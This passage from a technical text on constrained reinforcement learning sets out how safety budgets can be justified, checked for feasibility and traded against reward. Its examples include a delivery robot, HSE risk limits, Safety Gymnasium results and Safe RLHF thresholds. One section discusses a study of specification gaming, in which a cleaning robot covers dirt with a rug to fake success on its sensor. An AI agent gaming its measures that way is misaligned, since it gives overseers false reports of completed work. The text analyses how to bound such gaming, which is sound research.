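Task-specific budgets make sense for a benchmark, which is meant to distinguish between algorithms, but they would be hard to defend in a specification. With these budgets, a robot is allowed to hit twice as many things on Button as on Goal because Button is harder, and the people it hits have no reason to accept that. An engineer who deploys a robot needs a justification for the budget that doesn't depend on how well current algorithms perform.

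### Tolerable risk

Safety regulators have set numerical limits on harm for decades. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, published a document on the tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations in 1988 and revised it in 1992. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* explains that the document divided risk into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable, those in the bottom region are broadly acceptable, and those in between are tolerable under certain conditions.

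HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extended the scheme beyond the nuclear industry and suggested boundaries for it. The upper boundary is an annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have not chosen the risk. An annual risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for both groups.

These figures are better justified than 25. HSE set them by comparing industrial risks with other risks that people live with, and it received more than 150 responses to its consultation on the draft. But the upper boundary is easy to misuse as a budget. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticise how industry applies the figures and point out that a risk in the middle region is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The operator therefore has to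 keep reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost far more than it is worth.

A constrained Markov decision process imposes no such duty. The delivery robot with a budget of 2 contacts per trip uses all of it, because contacts below the limit carry no penalty. Ray and colleagues defend this feature by arguing that a safety requirement generally has a saturation point, beyond which further reductions no longer make the system meaningfully safer, and that the threshold represents this point. That describes the lower boundary in HSE's scheme, where risk becomes broadly acceptable, but at the upper boundary further reductions still matter a great deal.

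A designer who wants both parts of the scheme can combine a limit with a weight:

maximise J(π) − w·J_C(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where w is the amount of reward worth giving up to avoid one unit of cost. Suppose the robot's budget is 2. With w = 1, the fast route scores 6 and the slow route 5, so the robot goes fast as often as the budget allows and its cost is 2. With w = 2, the fast route scores 2 and the slow route 4, so the robot always goes slow and its cost falls to 1. The limit protects people if someone sets w too low. The alternative is to set the budget at the lower boundary, where nobody needs a weight, if the robot can meet it.

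### From a yearly risk to a budget per trip

A regulator's figure is a yearly risk to a person, whereas a budget is a cost per trip or episode. To convert one into the other, let r be the tolerated probability of harm in a year, N the number of trips that expose the person in that year, and h the probability that a contact causes harm. If b is the average number of contacts with the person per trip, the expected number of harmful contacts in a year is b·N·h. Keeping this at or below r requires

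b ≤ r/(N·h).

Suppose the delivery robot passes the same receptionist on 50,000 trips a year, and 1 in 1,000 contacts with a person causes serious harm. If the tolerated risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, then

b ≤ 0.0001/(50,000 × 0.001) = 0.000002,

or 2 contacts per million trips. HSE's figure of 1 in 10,000 is for deaths, so applying it to all serious harm is stricter than HSE suggests. This budget also needs its own cost function, which counts only contacts with people and not every obstacle.

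Each number in the formula should come from whoever is best placed to supply it. A regulator, ideally after hearing from the public, can decide what r should be. The designer can estimate h from the robot's speed, weight and padding. Only the operator knows N. If the operator doubles the number of trips, the budget per trip has to halve, even though the robot hasn't changed. A budget that the designer fixed before delivery can therefore become too high if the operator later adds trips.

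Under the formula, a designer can also justify a larger budget by lowering h. If better padding reduces h to 1 in 10,000, the budget rises to 20 contacts per million trips at the same risk to the receptionist. But if h was underestimated and is actually 1 in 100, the original budget exposes the receptionist to a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the agreed level.

The budget may also need to be adjusted for other hazards and for the number of people exposed. If five machines each expose the receptionist to the full risk r, the total risk is five times the tolerated level. And because r limits the risk to each individual, the total harm still grows with the number of people exposed. With 20 such robots in 20 buildings, every receptionist is within the limit, but one serious injury is expected every 500 years instead of every 10,000.

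Confirming that the robot meets this budget takes a very long test. If the true rate were exactly b, the probability of n trips without a contact would be about e^(−bn). To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than b, this probability must be at most 5%, which gives

n ≥ ln(20)/b ≈ 3/0.000002 ≈ 1.5 million trips.

One robot would need 30 years. A single contact during the test raises the requirement to about 2.4 million trips. With the better padding, 150,000 clean trips are enough, which would take one robot three years or nine robots about four months. These figures assume that trips are independent and that conditions stay the same as during the test. A software update that changes the policy restarts the count, unless someone can show that the new policy is at least as safe.

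The budget is also too small to work well as a training limit. If each training round consists of 1,000 trips, nearly every round has no contacts, and λ falls in each of those rounds by 0.000002 times the step size. A single contact raises a round's average to 0.001, and it then takes 499 rounds without contacts to bring λ back down. The budget is in effect zero, and it has the difficulties described in the previous section.

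An engineer can instead train on a more frequent event, such as passing within 30 centimetres of a person. If 1 in 1,000 such passes leads to a contact, the limit becomes 2 close passes per 1,000 trips, which the engineer can confirm in about 1,500 trips. Training may change this ratio, though, because it changes how the robot behaves near people. A robot that makes fewer close passes but at higher speed could meet the new limit while exceeding the old one, so the engineer would have to measure the ratio again on the trained policy.

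### What the people at risk can contribute

The tolerated risk r depends on whether the benefit is worth the risk. The people who bear the risk are well placed to judge that, but they need the numbers to do so. In its nuclear document, HSE says that the public ought to have an accurate account of important industrial risks and how industry controls them. It rejects the view that public discussion merely provokes objections to things that don't really bother people.

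The British government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* treats cost-benefit analysis as an important tool for working out how much society wants to spend to prevent harm. It also tells decision makers to take explicit steps to involve the public and find out what concerns people and why. For the delivery robot, this could mean telling staff that the proposed limit allows about one contact with the receptionist every ten years, and asking whether they would rather have slower deliveries. Staff would find that limit much easier to discuss than a penalty weight of 4/3.

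### Parity with human performance

Another common ground is that a machine should be allowed to do as much harm as the people it replaces. If human couriers in the building touch 1.5 obstacles per trip on average, the robot's budget is 1.5, and it can go fast on one trip in six for a reward of 6.67. This argument is easy to explain because people already accept, or at least tolerate, the present level of harm.

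The comparison has to use the same cost function on the same trips. Couriers may not report light contacts that the robot's sensors always record. A robot that works only in wide corridors should match the human rate there. The designer also has to decide which humans to match, because an average over all couriers includes tired and careless ones, whose contacts raise the robot's budget.

Even with good data, parity is a weak basis for a budget when a much lower rate is achievable. Here, d_min is 1, and the robot could make a third fewer contacts than the couriers by always taking the slow route. Parity per trip also doesn't limit total harm. If robots are cheap and the building makes ten times as many deliveries, contacts rise tenfold. Parity makes more sense as an upper limit on a budget than as the budget itself.

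### A bound on the harm that matters

Sometimes the designer can choose the cost so that the budget directly limits the harm. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) gives a small example in which the harm is a false report of success. A cleaning robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of which are dirty. It can vacuum up dirt and carry it to a bin, one unit at a time, or cover the dirt with a rug. A sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, whether they have been cleaned or covered.

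Osei defines a cost of 1 for each time the robot covers dirt, and a further cost of 1 if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Every cell that comes to look clean is then either a genuine disposal or a unit of cost, so in each episode

sensor gain = genuine disposals + cost.

If something stops the robot from ever exceeding a cost of K in an episode, then

genuine disposals ≥ sensor gain − K.

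K is therefore the largest number of false successes that the owner will accept per episode. If the limit applies to the average cost, K bounds only the average number of false successes per episode.

The bound limits deception but doesn't ensure that the robot cleans anything, because a robot that does nothing has a sensor gain of 0 and satisfies the bound with K = 0. The bound also holds only if the cost covers every trick available to the robot. If the robot could blind the sensor, cells would look clean at a cost of 0 and the inequality would fail. Outside this grid, the bound needs every false success to have a cost of at least 1, and designers can rarely be sure they have thought of every way a false success could occur.

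Osei's experiment used a fixed penalty weight of 2, so it did not test the cap. She trained the robot on a single layout, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. The final policy trained without the penalty covered dirt twice and disposed of none, while the one trained with it disposed of two units and covered none.

The paper says that the penalised robot also stopped abandoning dirt, but it reports a cost of 1 for that robot. Since the robot did no covering, the cost can only come from dirt it was still carrying at the end. The reported sensor gains of 2 and 3 are also inconsistent, because both robots started from the same layout and finished with the same sensor reading of 23. The proof is sound under its assumptions, but the experiment supports it only weakly.

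### A floor on performance

All the grounds so far lead to a ceiling on cost. A designer can instead set a floor on reward and minimise the cost:

minimise J_C(π), subject to J(π) ≥ R.

Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, used this form for robots whose motors switch rapidly between extremes. Such behaviour can earn full reward, but it wastes energy and wears out the hardware. There is no obvious value at which to cap control effort, but a designer can usually say how well the robot has to do its job.

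On three simulated tasks with a maximum reward of 1 per step, they set the floor at 0.9. A humanoid that had to stand up and stay standing earned about the same reward as one trained on the task's original reward, which includes a fixed bonus for gentle control, but used 80% less control effort. When the humanoid had to walk, it slowed down until its reward was close to the floor. Its reward averaged 0.903 over the second half of the episode, but the average over the whole episode, including the effort of getting up, was below the floor at 0.869.

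They also trained a simulated four-legged robot to reach a minimum speed with as little power as possible. When the minimum was 0.5 metres per second, the robot trained with the constrained method exceeded it by 0.05 and used 143 watts. Of the robots trained with fixed penalty weights that met the minimum, the one closest to it went 0.13 over and used 251 watts. When the minimum was 0.1, one fixed weight led to lower power use than the constrained method, 104 watts against 127, but the robot fell just short of the required speed.

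For the delivery robot, a reward floor of 22/3 and a cost budget of 2 lead to the same point on the best-reward curve, where the reward is 22/3 and the cost is 2. The choice between a floor and a budget matters when conditions change, because it decides who gains or loses.

| Contacts on the fast route | Budget of 2: reward | Budget of 2: cost | Floor of 22/3: reward | Floor of 22/3: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
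| 3 | 8 | 2 | 7.33 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 7.33 | 2 | 7.33 | 2 |
| 6 | 6.8 | 2 | 7.33 | 2.67 |

If someone clears part of the fast route, a robot with a budget earns more reward, while one with a floor makes fewer contacts. If the route gets more crowded, the robot with a floor keeps up its deliveries by hitting more things. A floor therefore suits energy and wear, which the operator pays for. When other people bear the harm, that harm needs a ceiling as well.

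Bohez and colleagues also trained a single policy that takes the minimum speed as an input, so an operator can change it without retraining. This worked within the training range of 0 to 0.5 metres per second. When they set the minimum to 0.6, the robot fell short by 0.04 and used more than twice as much power as it did with a minimum of 0.5.

### Thresholds in language-model training

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. They also had people label each response as safe or unsafe, and trained the cost model to give safe responses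 a negative cost and unsafe ones a positive cost. Zero is therefore the natural threshold, and developers can make it stricter with an adjustable offset.

Here the annotators effectively set the budget. Nobody has to justify a number such as 25, but the threshold's meaning depends on the annotators' instructions and on how well the cost model learned from their labels. Li and colleagues also fix the threshold at zero, and its meaning again depends on the labels.

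Because the learned cost can be negative, an average below zero doesn't imply that harmful responses are rare. Nine responses with a cost of −4 each and one harmful response with a cost of 6 have an average cost of −3. Results from Li and colleagues illustrate how weak a constraint on the average may be. They trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on the Safe RLHF data and used another language model to compare its responses with those of the model before reinforcement learning.

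| Training method | Average learned cost | Judged more harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | −0.57 | 60.7% |
| Safe RLHF | −2.97 | 76.5% |
| Li and colleagues' method | −3.03 | 82.1% |

The model trained on reward alone had an average cost below zero, so it would have met a limit of zero without any constraint. The other two models finished far below that limit with almost the same average cost, yet the judge preferred one method's responses noticeably more often. Li and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and explain the first result by noting that helpful responses tend to be harmless too. The practical lesson for anyone choosing a threshold is to count harmful responses directly as well as check the average.

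Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) use thresholds for a different purpose in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. Their reward combines several reward models, each of which measures one aspect of text quality. Higher scores go with better text up to a point and with worse text beyond it. They find that point for each reward model and use constraints to keep the score from going past it.

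One reason to set a threshold is that a measurement stops being reliable beyond a certain value. A developer can look for that value by experiment, but this requires a second, more trusted measure of quality to show where the generated text starts to get worse, and someone has to choose that measure.

### Does a budget only move the value judgement?

A sceptic could say that replacing a penalty weight with a budget changes little, because the designer is still deciding how much reward a collision is worth, only in different units. Ray and colleagues discuss a broader version of this objection, that constraints merely move the problem of specifying what people want, since designers can make mistakes in cost functions just as they can in reward functions.

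The objection is right that a budget implies an exchange rate between reward and cost. The delivery robot with a budget of 2 gives up 4/3 units of reward for each contact it avoids, and whoever set that budget accepted that exchange, knowingly or not. The objection also holds for any budget that someone chose by watching the reward. A benchmark author who sets looser limits for harder tasks is trading reward against cost, just as they would by choosing a weight.

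But setting a penalty weight requires knowing what a delivery is worth, while setting a budget doesn't. The limit of 2 contacts per million trips follows from a tolerated risk, a number of trips and an injury rate. A weight also becomes wrong when the value of a delivery changes. Suppose the penalty is 2 per contact, which keeps the robot on the slow route. If the company then doubles the reward for every route, the fast route scores 20 − 8 = 12 and the slow route 12 − 2 = 10, so the robot switches to the fast route and its contacts quadruple. Under a budget, the number of contacts allowed stays the same when the reward doubles.

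Ray and colleagues reply that separating what an agent should do from what it must not do makes safety requirements easier to learn and transfer. A cost for striking a person applies whatever the robot is building, whereas a reward for assembling one product is little help in assembling another. They present this as a conjecture. It is plausible for the cost function but doesn't extend to the budget. Li and colleagues' budget of 20 barely affected reward on some tasks and removed most of it on others. A tolerable rate of contacts also depends on how many trips the robot makes and how hard it hits. A designer who reuses a cost function in a new setting therefore has to work out the budget again.

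## Testing whether a budget can be met and what it costs in reward

A budget based on a tolerated risk may still be impossible to meet, or it may leave the robot able to do almost no useful work. Before committing to a budget, designers can estimate the lowest cost that any policy can reach, check that a single policy can meet all their limits at once, and then measure how much reward is achievable at several budgets.

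### Minimising cost alone

The test for a single budget is to train an agent only to minimize its cost. The agent's expected cost is an estimate of d_min, and any budget at or above d_min is feasible. The resulting policy is not fit for use because it may give up reward needlessly, as the delivery robot would if it chose the slow route with the idle stop.

If the designers know every transition probability and an episode lasts H steps, they can compute d_min exactly by working backwards. Let m_h(s) be the lowest expected cost from step h onwards, starting in state s. Nothing happens after the last step, so m_{H+1}(s) = 0, and for earlier steps

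m_h(s) = min over a of [c(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a) · m_{h+1}(s′)].

The average of m₁ over the starting states is d_min. The computing time grows with H·S²·A, where H is the number of steps, S the number of states and A the number of actions (McMahan, 2024, *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*). With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, that is about a billion simple operations, which a laptop can do in seconds.

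### A linear program for small problems

Backward induction handles one cost at a time. For several budgets in a small, known problem, a linear program settles the matter. Its variables are the state-action frequencies x(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. The program is

maximise Σ r(s, a) · x(s, a)

subject to

Σ_a x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′|s, a) · x(s, a) for every state s′,

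Σ cᵢ(s, a) · x(s, a) ≤ dᵢ for every cost i,

x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every s and a,

where μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. The equations make the visits add up: visits to a state are those that begin there plus those that arrive from elsewhere. *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) builds a learning algorithm on a program of this kind and credits it to Altman's 1999 work on CMDPs.

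Every policy produces frequencies that satisfy the equations. Conversely, any frequencies that satisfy them belong to a policy, which the designer can read off as

π(a|s) = x(s, a) / Σ_b x(s, b).

*Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives this correspondence for fixed-length episodes, and it also holds in the discounted case. The program therefore has a solution exactly when some policy meets every budget. If no policy does, the solver reports that the program is infeasible, which proves that the budgets cannot all be met at once.

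For the delivery robot, the variables are the shares of trips on the three routes, and the solver would report that a budget of 0.5 is infeasible.

The proof depends on the accuracy of the model. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, ran the program on a grid world in which the agent's moves sometimes fail. When moves failed too often, the solver found no policy within the budget, although the same budget was feasible when moves failed less often. A designer who is unsure how often moves will fail should run the program at both the lowest and highest plausible failure rates.

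The program also assumes that the agent may choose its actions at random. If it must instead take a fixed action in each situation, feasibility is still easy to check for one budget on expected cost, because backward induction finds a minimum-cost policy of that kind. McMahan notes that with two or more budgets, even finding one fixed-action policy that meets them all is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem.

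### When training misses the budget

Robots with cameras have far too many states for a linear program, so engineers have to train a neural network to minimise cost. If the trained agent meets the budget, and engineers have measured its cost on enough episodes, then the budget is feasible. The budget may still be feasible if the agent exceeds it, because this training run may have failed to find a policy that meets it.

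Testing whether a policy meets its budget can take many episodes when its average cost is close to the limit. Suppose the delivery robot goes fast on 30% of its trips, which gives an average cost of 1.9 per trip. The cost varies so much between trips that an engineer would need a little over 500 trips to be reasonably confident that the average is below the limit of 2.

Failing to meet a cost limit with one training method can be misleading, because another method may meet it. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to press buttons under a cost limit of 10. The average cost ended at 15.6 with a PID rule for the multiplier and at 11.4 with a fixed multiplier chosen for that limit. Either result alone might suggest that 10 is too strict, but the ordinary dual update reached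 an average cost of 7.8.

Several checks help to tell an impossible budget from poor learning:

- Repeat the cost-only training with several random seeds and a second algorithm. If the runs end at clearly different costs, some of them have not found the minimum.
- Write a cautious policy by hand, such as braking or standing still, and measure its cost. If it does better than the trained agent, the training is at fault.
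- Turn off exploration noise during evaluation, since random actions can cause contacts that the learned policy would have avoided.
- Put the simulator back to a moment just before a costly event and search for actions that avoid it. If there are none, go back further, because the agent may already have been in an infeasible state.
- Check the units. A discounted budget next to an undiscounted cost can make an easy limit look impossible.

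Even if every run stops at the same cost, that doesn't prove the budget infeasible, because they may all have missed the same manoeuvre. A proof needs a lower bound on cost. One way to get it is to find a function f for which

f(s) ≤ c(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a) · f(s′)

in every state and for every action. Applying the inequality again and again along an episode shows that no policy starting in s can have an expected cost below f(s). If the average of f over the starting states exceeds the budget, the problem is infeasible. The inequality has to hold everywhere, so a neural network that satisfies it on a sample of states isn't enough. Often a bottleneck gives a simpler argument. If every route goes through a door that the robot clips on 3 trips in 10 whatever it does, no policy can average fewer than 0.3 contacts per trip.

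Brahmanage and Kumar estimate the minimum cost from a fixed dataset, using an algorithm that never evaluates actions outside it. This avoids unreliable guesses about untried actions, but the estimate reflects only the safest behaviour that the data supports, so a safer manoeuvre that nobody recorded would not lower it.

### Limits that clash

Several budgets can each pass the minimum-cost test and still be impossible to meet together. Suppose a patrol robot must spend at least 60% of its time in area A and at least 60% in area B, and the areas don't overlap. It could meet either requirement by staying in one area, but not both, because the two shares would add up to at least 120%. The best it can do for both at once is 50% each, or 45% each if travelling between the areas takes 10 steps of a 100-step episode.

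In terms of costs, the robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside A and a separate cost of 1 for each step outside B, and each cost has a budget of 0.4 per step. Either cost can be reduced to 0 on its own. But the robot is always outside at least one of the areas, so the two costs add up to at least 1 on every step. The budgets add up to only 0.8, so they can't both be met.

The same method works for any pair of budgets. For non-negative weights w₁ and w₂, minimising w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ is an ordinary problem with a single cost. If the lowest possible value is above w₁d₁ + w₂d₂, no policy meets both budgets. In a finite problem with randomised policies, the converse also holds: if no policy meets both budgets, some pair of weights gives a lowest value above that threshold. With a neural network, as before, training may not have found the lowest value.

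A minimum reward can also conflict with a budget. The delivery robot can earn a reward of at least 8 per trip or keep its contacts to 2 per trip, but not both, because the highest reward at a budget of 2 is 7.33. The designers need the whole curve of highest reward against budget to see such conflicts in advance.

### The best-reward curve and its slope

In a small problem, designers can trace V*(d) by solving the linear program at a series of budgets. The curve never falls as the budget grows, because a policy that meets a strict budget also meets a looser one. It is also concave, meaning it never gets steeper from left to right.

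To see why, take the best policies for two budgets, d₁ and d₂. At the start of each episode, pick the policy for d₁ with probability θ and the other one otherwise, and follow it to the end. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) calls this a mixture policy. Its expected cost is at most θd₁ + (1 − θ)d₂ and its expected reward is the same weighted average of the two rewards. The best policy for the intermediate budget must do at least as well, so

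V*(θd₁ + (1 − θ)d₂) ≥ θV*(d₁) + (1 − θ)V*(d₂).

The slope of the curve is the multiplier. Let λ* be optimal for a budget d. No policy then has a Lagrangian above V*(d), and applying this to the best policy for another budget d′ gives

V*(d′) ≤ V*(d) + λ*(d′ − d).

This is a straight line of slope λ* that touches the curve at d and never goes below it, so solving the problem at one budget gives an upper limit on the reward achievable at any other. Where the curve is smooth, the line is its tangent at d, and λ* is the slope of the curve there. For the delivery robot, both the slope and the multiplier are 4/3 at every budget between 1 and 4, so raising the budget from 2 to 2.3 adds 0.4 units of reward.

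The robot's curve is a single straight line because only two routes are useful. Suppose the building also has a medium route, with a reward of 9 and a cost of 2.

| Budget | Best reward, original routes | Best reward with medium route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 6.67 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 7.33 | 9 |
| 3 | 8.67 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 |

Each extra contact now adds 3 units of reward up to a budget of 2, and half a unit after that. The curve has a corner at 2, where every multiplier from 1/2 to 3 is optimal. Curves for finite problems always consist of straight pieces because the possible frequencies form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners. *Online Reinforcement Learning in Markov Decision Process Using Linear Programming* (2023) explains this for episodic problems.

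The slope doesn't show how close a budget is to being infeasible. With the original routes, it is 4/3 at budgets of both 1.1 and 3, yet a budget of 0.9 is impossible, so the minimum-cost test has to come first. The curve also doesn't determine how much harm is acceptable. The people who set the limit can use the curve to see how many deliveries they would lose under a stricter one, and if no policy meets the limit they wanted, the slope can help them decide how far to loosen it.

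### Measured curves on eight tasks

Nobody can compute V*(d) for neural networks, but Spoor and colleagues measured an approximation on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks in a study posted in October 2025 and revised in March 2026. In four tasks a simple wheeled robot navigates among hazards, and in the other four a walking or hopping robot has to run under a speed limit. They trained PPO agents at 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, with ten random seeds per value, and plotted average reward against average cost at the end of training.

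The shape of the curve differs a good deal between tasks. On the circling task, Spoor and colleagues describe it as steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat beyond that. On the button task it is nearly straight. For the hopping robot it rises steeply up to a cost of about 25, flattens until about 300 and then becomes steep again. Changing the limit can therefore affect reward a lot or hardly at all, even within one task.

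Agents trained with the ordinary dual update at two cost limits per task had average costs that stayed below the limit or exceeded it by less than 3.

| Task | Limits | Reward at lower limit | Reward at higher limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 and 25 | 42.4 | 41.8 |
| Goal | 10 and 25 | 6.6 | 22.8 |
| Button | 10 and 25 | 0.5 | 5.6 |
| Push | 10 and 25 | 0.6 | 4.4 |
| Hopper | 25 and 400 | 1,683 | 1,683 |
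| Walker2d | 25 and 400 | 3,128 | 3,400 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 and 400 | 2,746 | 2,940 |
| Ant | 25 and 400 | 3,387 | 2,727 |

Raising the limit from 10 to 25 more than tripled the reward on Goal but did not increase it on Circle. The Circle result is hard to reconcile with the claim that limits below 20 are highly restrictive there. The steep part of the Circle curve probably ends at a lower cost, though the variation in rewards between seeds makes this uncertain.

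Some of these numbers cannot be points on V*(d). Loosening the limit can never lower the best attainable reward, so the drop on Ant must come from the training. V*(d) must also be concave, and the hopping robot's measured curve is not. An engineer could get more reward than the flat part of that curve shows by taking the trained policy from each end of it and picking one of the two at random at the start of every episode. The average cost would fall between the two policies' costs, and the average reward would lie on the straight line between their points, above the measured curve. This does not help if the limit applies to every episode, because each episode would still follow one policy or the other.

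A measured curve is thus a lower estimate of V*(d), and it depends on the algorithm. In a preliminary test on Circle with five seeds, SAC gave a less favourable curve than PPO. Tightening the limit gives up more reward where the curve is steep, but Spoor and colleagues caution that these regions are not necessarily harder to learn.

Their results confirm how sensitive training is to λ. For a limit of 25, the best fixed value ranged from 0.73 on Push to 4.33 on Button. Lowering the limit on Push to 10 raised the best value to 2.24. Even with the chosen values, average costs were often not close to the limit. On Circle, the average cost was 4.8 for a limit of 25. On HalfCheetah, it was 284 for a limit of 400, with a standard deviation of 428 across seeds, so some runs were far over the limit.

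These values of λ are not slopes in units of reward per unit of cost. Spoor and colleagues multiply the cost gradient by

β = ‖gradient of reward‖ / ‖gradient of cost‖,

so that λ = 1 always gives reward and cost equal influence on the update. The effective price of a unit of cost is λβ, and β changes during training. This makes λ easier to compare between tasks, but anyone who wants the slope has to take it from the plotted curve.

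For benchmarks, they recommend testing each task at two cost limits, one in a steep region and one in a flat region, such as 15 and 40 on Goal or 20 and 150 on Circle. This is sound advice for comparing algorithms, since no update rule for λ was best at every limit in their own comparison.

### Policies that take the budget as an input

Tracing a curve by training a new agent for every point takes many training runs. Spoor and colleagues needed 2,480 in all. Another option is to train one policy π(a|s, d) that receives the budget d along with the state s, so an operator can change the budget at run time. With such a policy, the delivery robot would go fast on a third of its trips at a budget of 2 and on half of them at 2.5.

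*Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) developed this idea for agents that learn by interacting with a simulator. Its method, CCPO, collects data at only a few budgets and fills in the rest in two steps.

The first step learns to predict future reward and future cost at any budget. CCPO writes each prediction as a product,

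Q(s, a|d) = ψ(s, a) · z(d),

where the features ψ depend only on the situation and the vector z only on the budget. If z changes smoothly, the agent can estimate it between the budgets it has tried. In the second step, CCPO picks many budgets, including untried ones, and works out an improved action distribution for each:

q(a|s, d) ∝ π_old(a|s, d) · exp[(Q_reward − λQ_cost)/η].

A small convex optimisation finds λ and η for that budget, where η controls how far the new distribution moves from the old one. The policy network then learns to match all these distributions.

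Yao and colleagues trained on budgets of 20, 40 and 60 and tested on 13 budgets from 10 to 70, ten of which were new to the agent. They compared CCPO with two simpler methods. One adds the budget to the state of a standard Lagrangian method, here SAC. The other trains a separate TRPO policy for each of the three budgets and blends the two policies with the nearest budgets. The table shows how far agents exceeded the new budgets on average.

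| Task | CCPO | Budget added to state | Blend of two policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 0.8 | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| Car-Circle | 1.5 | 12.7 | 9.1 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.5 | 15.0 | 7.2 |
| Drone-Run | 0.3 | 10.0 | 60.4 |
| Ant-Run | 3.3 | 7.8 | 0.03 |

CCPO stayed much closer to the budget than the TRPO blend on four of the five tasks. On Ant-Run, the TRPO blend was safer than CCPO but earned 8% less reward. A similar blend of PPO policies was slightly safer than CCPO on Drone-Circle but earned little more than half the reward. Even with twice as many trained budgets, the TRPO blend still had an average excess of 12.5 across all 13 budgets on the four tasks other than Ant-Run.

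The large errors from blending do not contradict the argument for concavity, which relies on drawing one policy per episode. The expected cost is then the weighted average of the two policies' expected costs. Blending their outputs at every step creates a new behaviour, whose cost may be far from that average.

Yao and colleagues also prove a bound on the excess that shrinks as the number of trained budgets grows. They assume that z(d) is close to a polynomial in the budget, which is reasonable where behaviour changes gradually but doubtful near a corner such as the one the medium route creates.

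Most of the later methods learn from recorded data. *SaFormer* (2023), an early example, met 11 of 12 limits on a simulated running task without retraining, failing only at the strictest limit on the smallest dataset. Bohez and colleagues' speed-conditioned robot had also failed when given a target speed beyond its training range. Such policies most need checking at strict budgets, because few recorded episodes have very low costs. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces CAPS, a simpler method that switches between policies at run time according to the current limit.

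Brahmanage and Kumar's method, BCRL, applies the minimum-cost test at every decision. It first learns m(s), the lowest expected future cost from each state, and q(s, a), the lowest expected cost after taking action a there. The agent then maximises reward using only actions with q(s, a) ≤ δ, where δ is its remaining budget.

Suppose an episode consists of ten deliveries with a total budget of 20 contacts. A fast first trip would use 4 contacts and the other nine trips need at least 9, for a total of 13, which is within the budget. After three fast trips, the robot has 8 contacts left for seven trips. If the next trip were also fast, those seven would need at least 4 + 6 = 10 contacts, so the rule does not allow it. The robot makes 19 contacts in total and earns a reward of 72, slightly less than the 73.3 that the best randomised policy averages with 20 contacts.

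When chance plays a part, subtracting each cost from the budget is not enough, because bad luck could leave the robot with no permitted action. BCRL instead updates the budget by

δ′ = m(s′) + (δ − q(s, a))/γ.

The agent keeps any budget it had above the minimum, and the minimum is recalculated for its new state. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that the expected cost stays within the original budget if that budget was feasible and m and q are exact. However, an unlucky agent receives a larger remaining budget, so the guarantee applies to the average cost across episodes, not to each episode.

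BCRL was tested on 38 tasks at three cost limits each. Its average cost was below the limit on all 38, and it had the highest reward among safe methods on 16. On the 21 Safety Gymnasium tasks, its cost averaged 57% of the limit, compared with 76% for CAPS and, for two methods from 2025, 110% (LSPC) and 318% (CCAC). These figures average over the three limits, so a policy could exceed one limit and still count as safe. The spread was also wide, with cost on the easier button task averaging 79% of the limit with a standard deviation of 210%.

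During training, BCRL samples budgets from the whole possible range, which includes the test limits, so this is not quite a test of unseen budgets either. CCPO's test was harder in this respect because its agents collected data at only three budgets, although Yao and colleagues used far fewer tasks. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a late September preprint, also claims robust adaptation to changing limits without retraining.

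A policy network will produce actions for any budget an operator enters, including 0.5 for the delivery robot. BCRL offers a partial safeguard by letting the operator compare the requested budget with the average of m over the starting states. For any such policy, the engineers can enter a series of budgets and plot the measured cost against them. Where the cost stops falling as the budget decreases, the policy has reached its own minimum, and the engineers should block lower settings until the checks on cost-only training show whether a better policy exists.

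## What learning algorithms do when no policy meets the budget

If nobody tests the budget first, training can start with one that no policy can meet. The common algorithms do not check for this. Some keep increasing the weight on cost, some stop learning about reward, and some cannot compute the quantity they are supposed to maximise. The engineer has to recognise the problem from the training log, where it can look like slow learning.

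### Why λ grows without limit

Lagrangian methods look for the λ that minimises the best attainable Lagrangian,

D(λ) = max over π of [J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)].

If the budget d is below the minimum achievable cost d_min, every policy is over budget by at least d_min − d. Writing J_max for the highest reward of any policy, this gives

D(λ) ≤ J_max − λ(d_min − d).

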